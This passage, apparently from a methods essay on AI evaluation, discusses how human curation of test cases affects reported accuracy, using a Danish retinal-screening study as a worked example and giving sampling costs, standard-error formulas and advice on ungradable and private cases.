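The time spent on curation matters because preparing a task for an agent can take as long as doing it by hand. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to prepare a request for an agent and 25 minutes to do the whole job by hand, a perfect agent saves only five minutes, which an accuracy of 100% would not show.

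### The form applied to the Danish retinal study

The study by Krogh and colleagues, which took the right answers from an eye clinic's better photographs, fills much of the form, but its accuracy results leave some important boxes empty:

| Box | What the study supplies | What the accuracy results leave empty |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Eye screening in general practice, from photographs taken without eye drops | |
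| Cases | No patients over 70; no images on which the ophthalmologists disagreed about disease; 62 of 336 images judged ungradable | Results for older patients and disputed images |
| Human steps | Trained staff took the photographs and judged their quality | Staff time |
| Information added | None beyond the photograph | |
| Help during the run | Staff had instructions to retake poor photographs | The number of retakes |
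| Scores | Sensitivity of 73.7% with the ungradable images and 80.0% without; specificity of 90.2% and 88.8% | Scores on the first photographs, before any retakes |
| Human comparators | Ophthalmologists supplied the right answers from the clinic's photographs | A person's score on the practices' photographs |
| Runs | The software never rejected a photograph as unusable | |

The missing human score would help explain why the software failed to flag five of the 19 diseased images. If ophthalmologists missed the same disease in the practices' photographs, better photographs would probably help more than better software. If they saw it, the software would be at fault. Researchers could find out without recruiting new patients by asking ophthalmologists who haven't seen the clinic's photographs to read the ones from the practices.

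A score on the first photographs would help a practice whose staff have less training or less time for retakes. It would be available only if the cameras had kept the rejected pictures, but future studies could easily save every attempt. Even a complete reporting form couldn't make up for the small number of diseased images, so it should give confidence intervals beside the scores.

### The cost of raw tests, and when a sample is enough

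Testing on raw cases takes more work, because somebody has to find the cases, run longer tests and often grade the answers by hand. Evaluators who lack the resources for a full test can usually still run a smaller one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends estimating the effect of a flaw from a sample when resources are short, and the same approach works for human curation.

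Suppose a case costs $5 to test with curation and $50 without it. Testing 1,000 cases both ways would cost $55,000. Testing all 1,000 with curation and a random 100 of them without it would cost $10,000.

The precision of the result depends on how many answers change. If *L* is the number of cases that the model gets right only with the help, *G* the number it gets right only without it, and *n* the size of the sample, then

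standard error of the curation gap = √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose that removing human curation from 100 cases makes the model fail 32 it had solved and solve 2 it had failed. The gap is then 30 percentage points, with a standard error of √(34 − 9) / 100, or 5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 40 points, which is precise enough to show that the model depends heavily on the curation.

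Measuring a small gap requires a larger sample. If the model loses 8 cases and gains 3, the gap is 5 points, but the interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 12. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points.

A random sample of uncurated cases is enough to estimate the average effect of a curation step when the evaluator expects that effect to be large, or to rule out a large effect. The sample has to come from all the cases people considered, including those they later dropped. A sample of only the cases they kept can show how the AI scores without the information people added, but not how dropping the other cases changed the score.

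Random sampling works badly for rare diseases. A random 100 of the 336 Danish images would include only about six that showed disease. Researchers could instead take all 19 images that showed disease and a random sample of the healthy ones, which wouldn't distort sensitivity or specificity.

Testers also need to search deliberately for rare but dangerous failures. If an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong insurer once in 200 cases, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no such error (0.995¹⁰⁰). Testers would do better to build cases in which the mistake is likely, and to report the results separately from the average.

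### Cases that nobody can grade

Some raw cases have no answer that graders can agree on. A vague request to a programmer may have many good solutions, and a blurred photograph may not show whether the patient has a disease. If a test marks answers to such cases wrong, the score will partly reflect the grader's judgment.

Sometimes the correct answer is established later, from better information. In the Danish study and the trial of Google's AMIE, the system worked from the original input, while the graders had more information.

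When they have no better information, evaluators can report the lowest and highest possible scores instead of dropping cases that can't be graded, as Scheetz and colleagues did for patients with ungradable photographs. Suppose a model answers 100 raw cases, graders can judge 80 of the answers, and 64 of those are correct. The model scores 80% on the gradable cases, but its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on how many of the other 20 answers are correct. If the range is too wide to settle the claim about raw cases, evaluators should say so and present the published score as applying only to gradable cases.

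### Private records

Hospitals and companies often can't publish their raw data, which is usually more sensitive than curated data because curation includes removing names and personal details. But they can usually publish the counts, descriptions and scores that the form requires. If a category contains only one or two patients, they can combine it with another so that nobody can recognise those patients.

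Readers have to trust whoever did the counting. Lin and colleagues describe this difficulty with self-driving cars, where the operator often has both the most complete records and an interest in the result. Access to Waymo's mileage data made it possible to compare its crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers, a comparison that public crash reports alone couldn't support. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about the methods and, where possible, independent replication. A hospital could let an outside team run the test on the hospital's computers and publish only the totals.

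Keeping the cases private also has the advantage that future models can't learn the answers from them. Publishing a few invented examples would still show readers what the inputs looked like.

### When the test should keep the human help

A curated test is the right one if people will give the system the same help in practice. If a pathologist will always choose the region of tissue that the software reads, a test on whole slides would measure a task the software will never do. Removing the pathologist from the test might lower the score, but the hospital wouldn't learn anything it needs to know.

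The evaluator should describe the human curation, because a hospital that uses the software will have to provide it. Regions chosen by a leading specialist may give a better score than those chosen by a hurried trainee. Liu and colleagues add that when the instructions are unclear, nobody can tell whether an error came from the software or from a user who departed from the procedure.

The people who help in the test should therefore resemble those who will help later. In the Danish practices, a few staff relied on the software to catch poor photographs. If photography specialists had checked every picture in a test, its results would have overstated the performance those practices could expect, even though the report could truthfully have said that a person checks the photographs in both settings.
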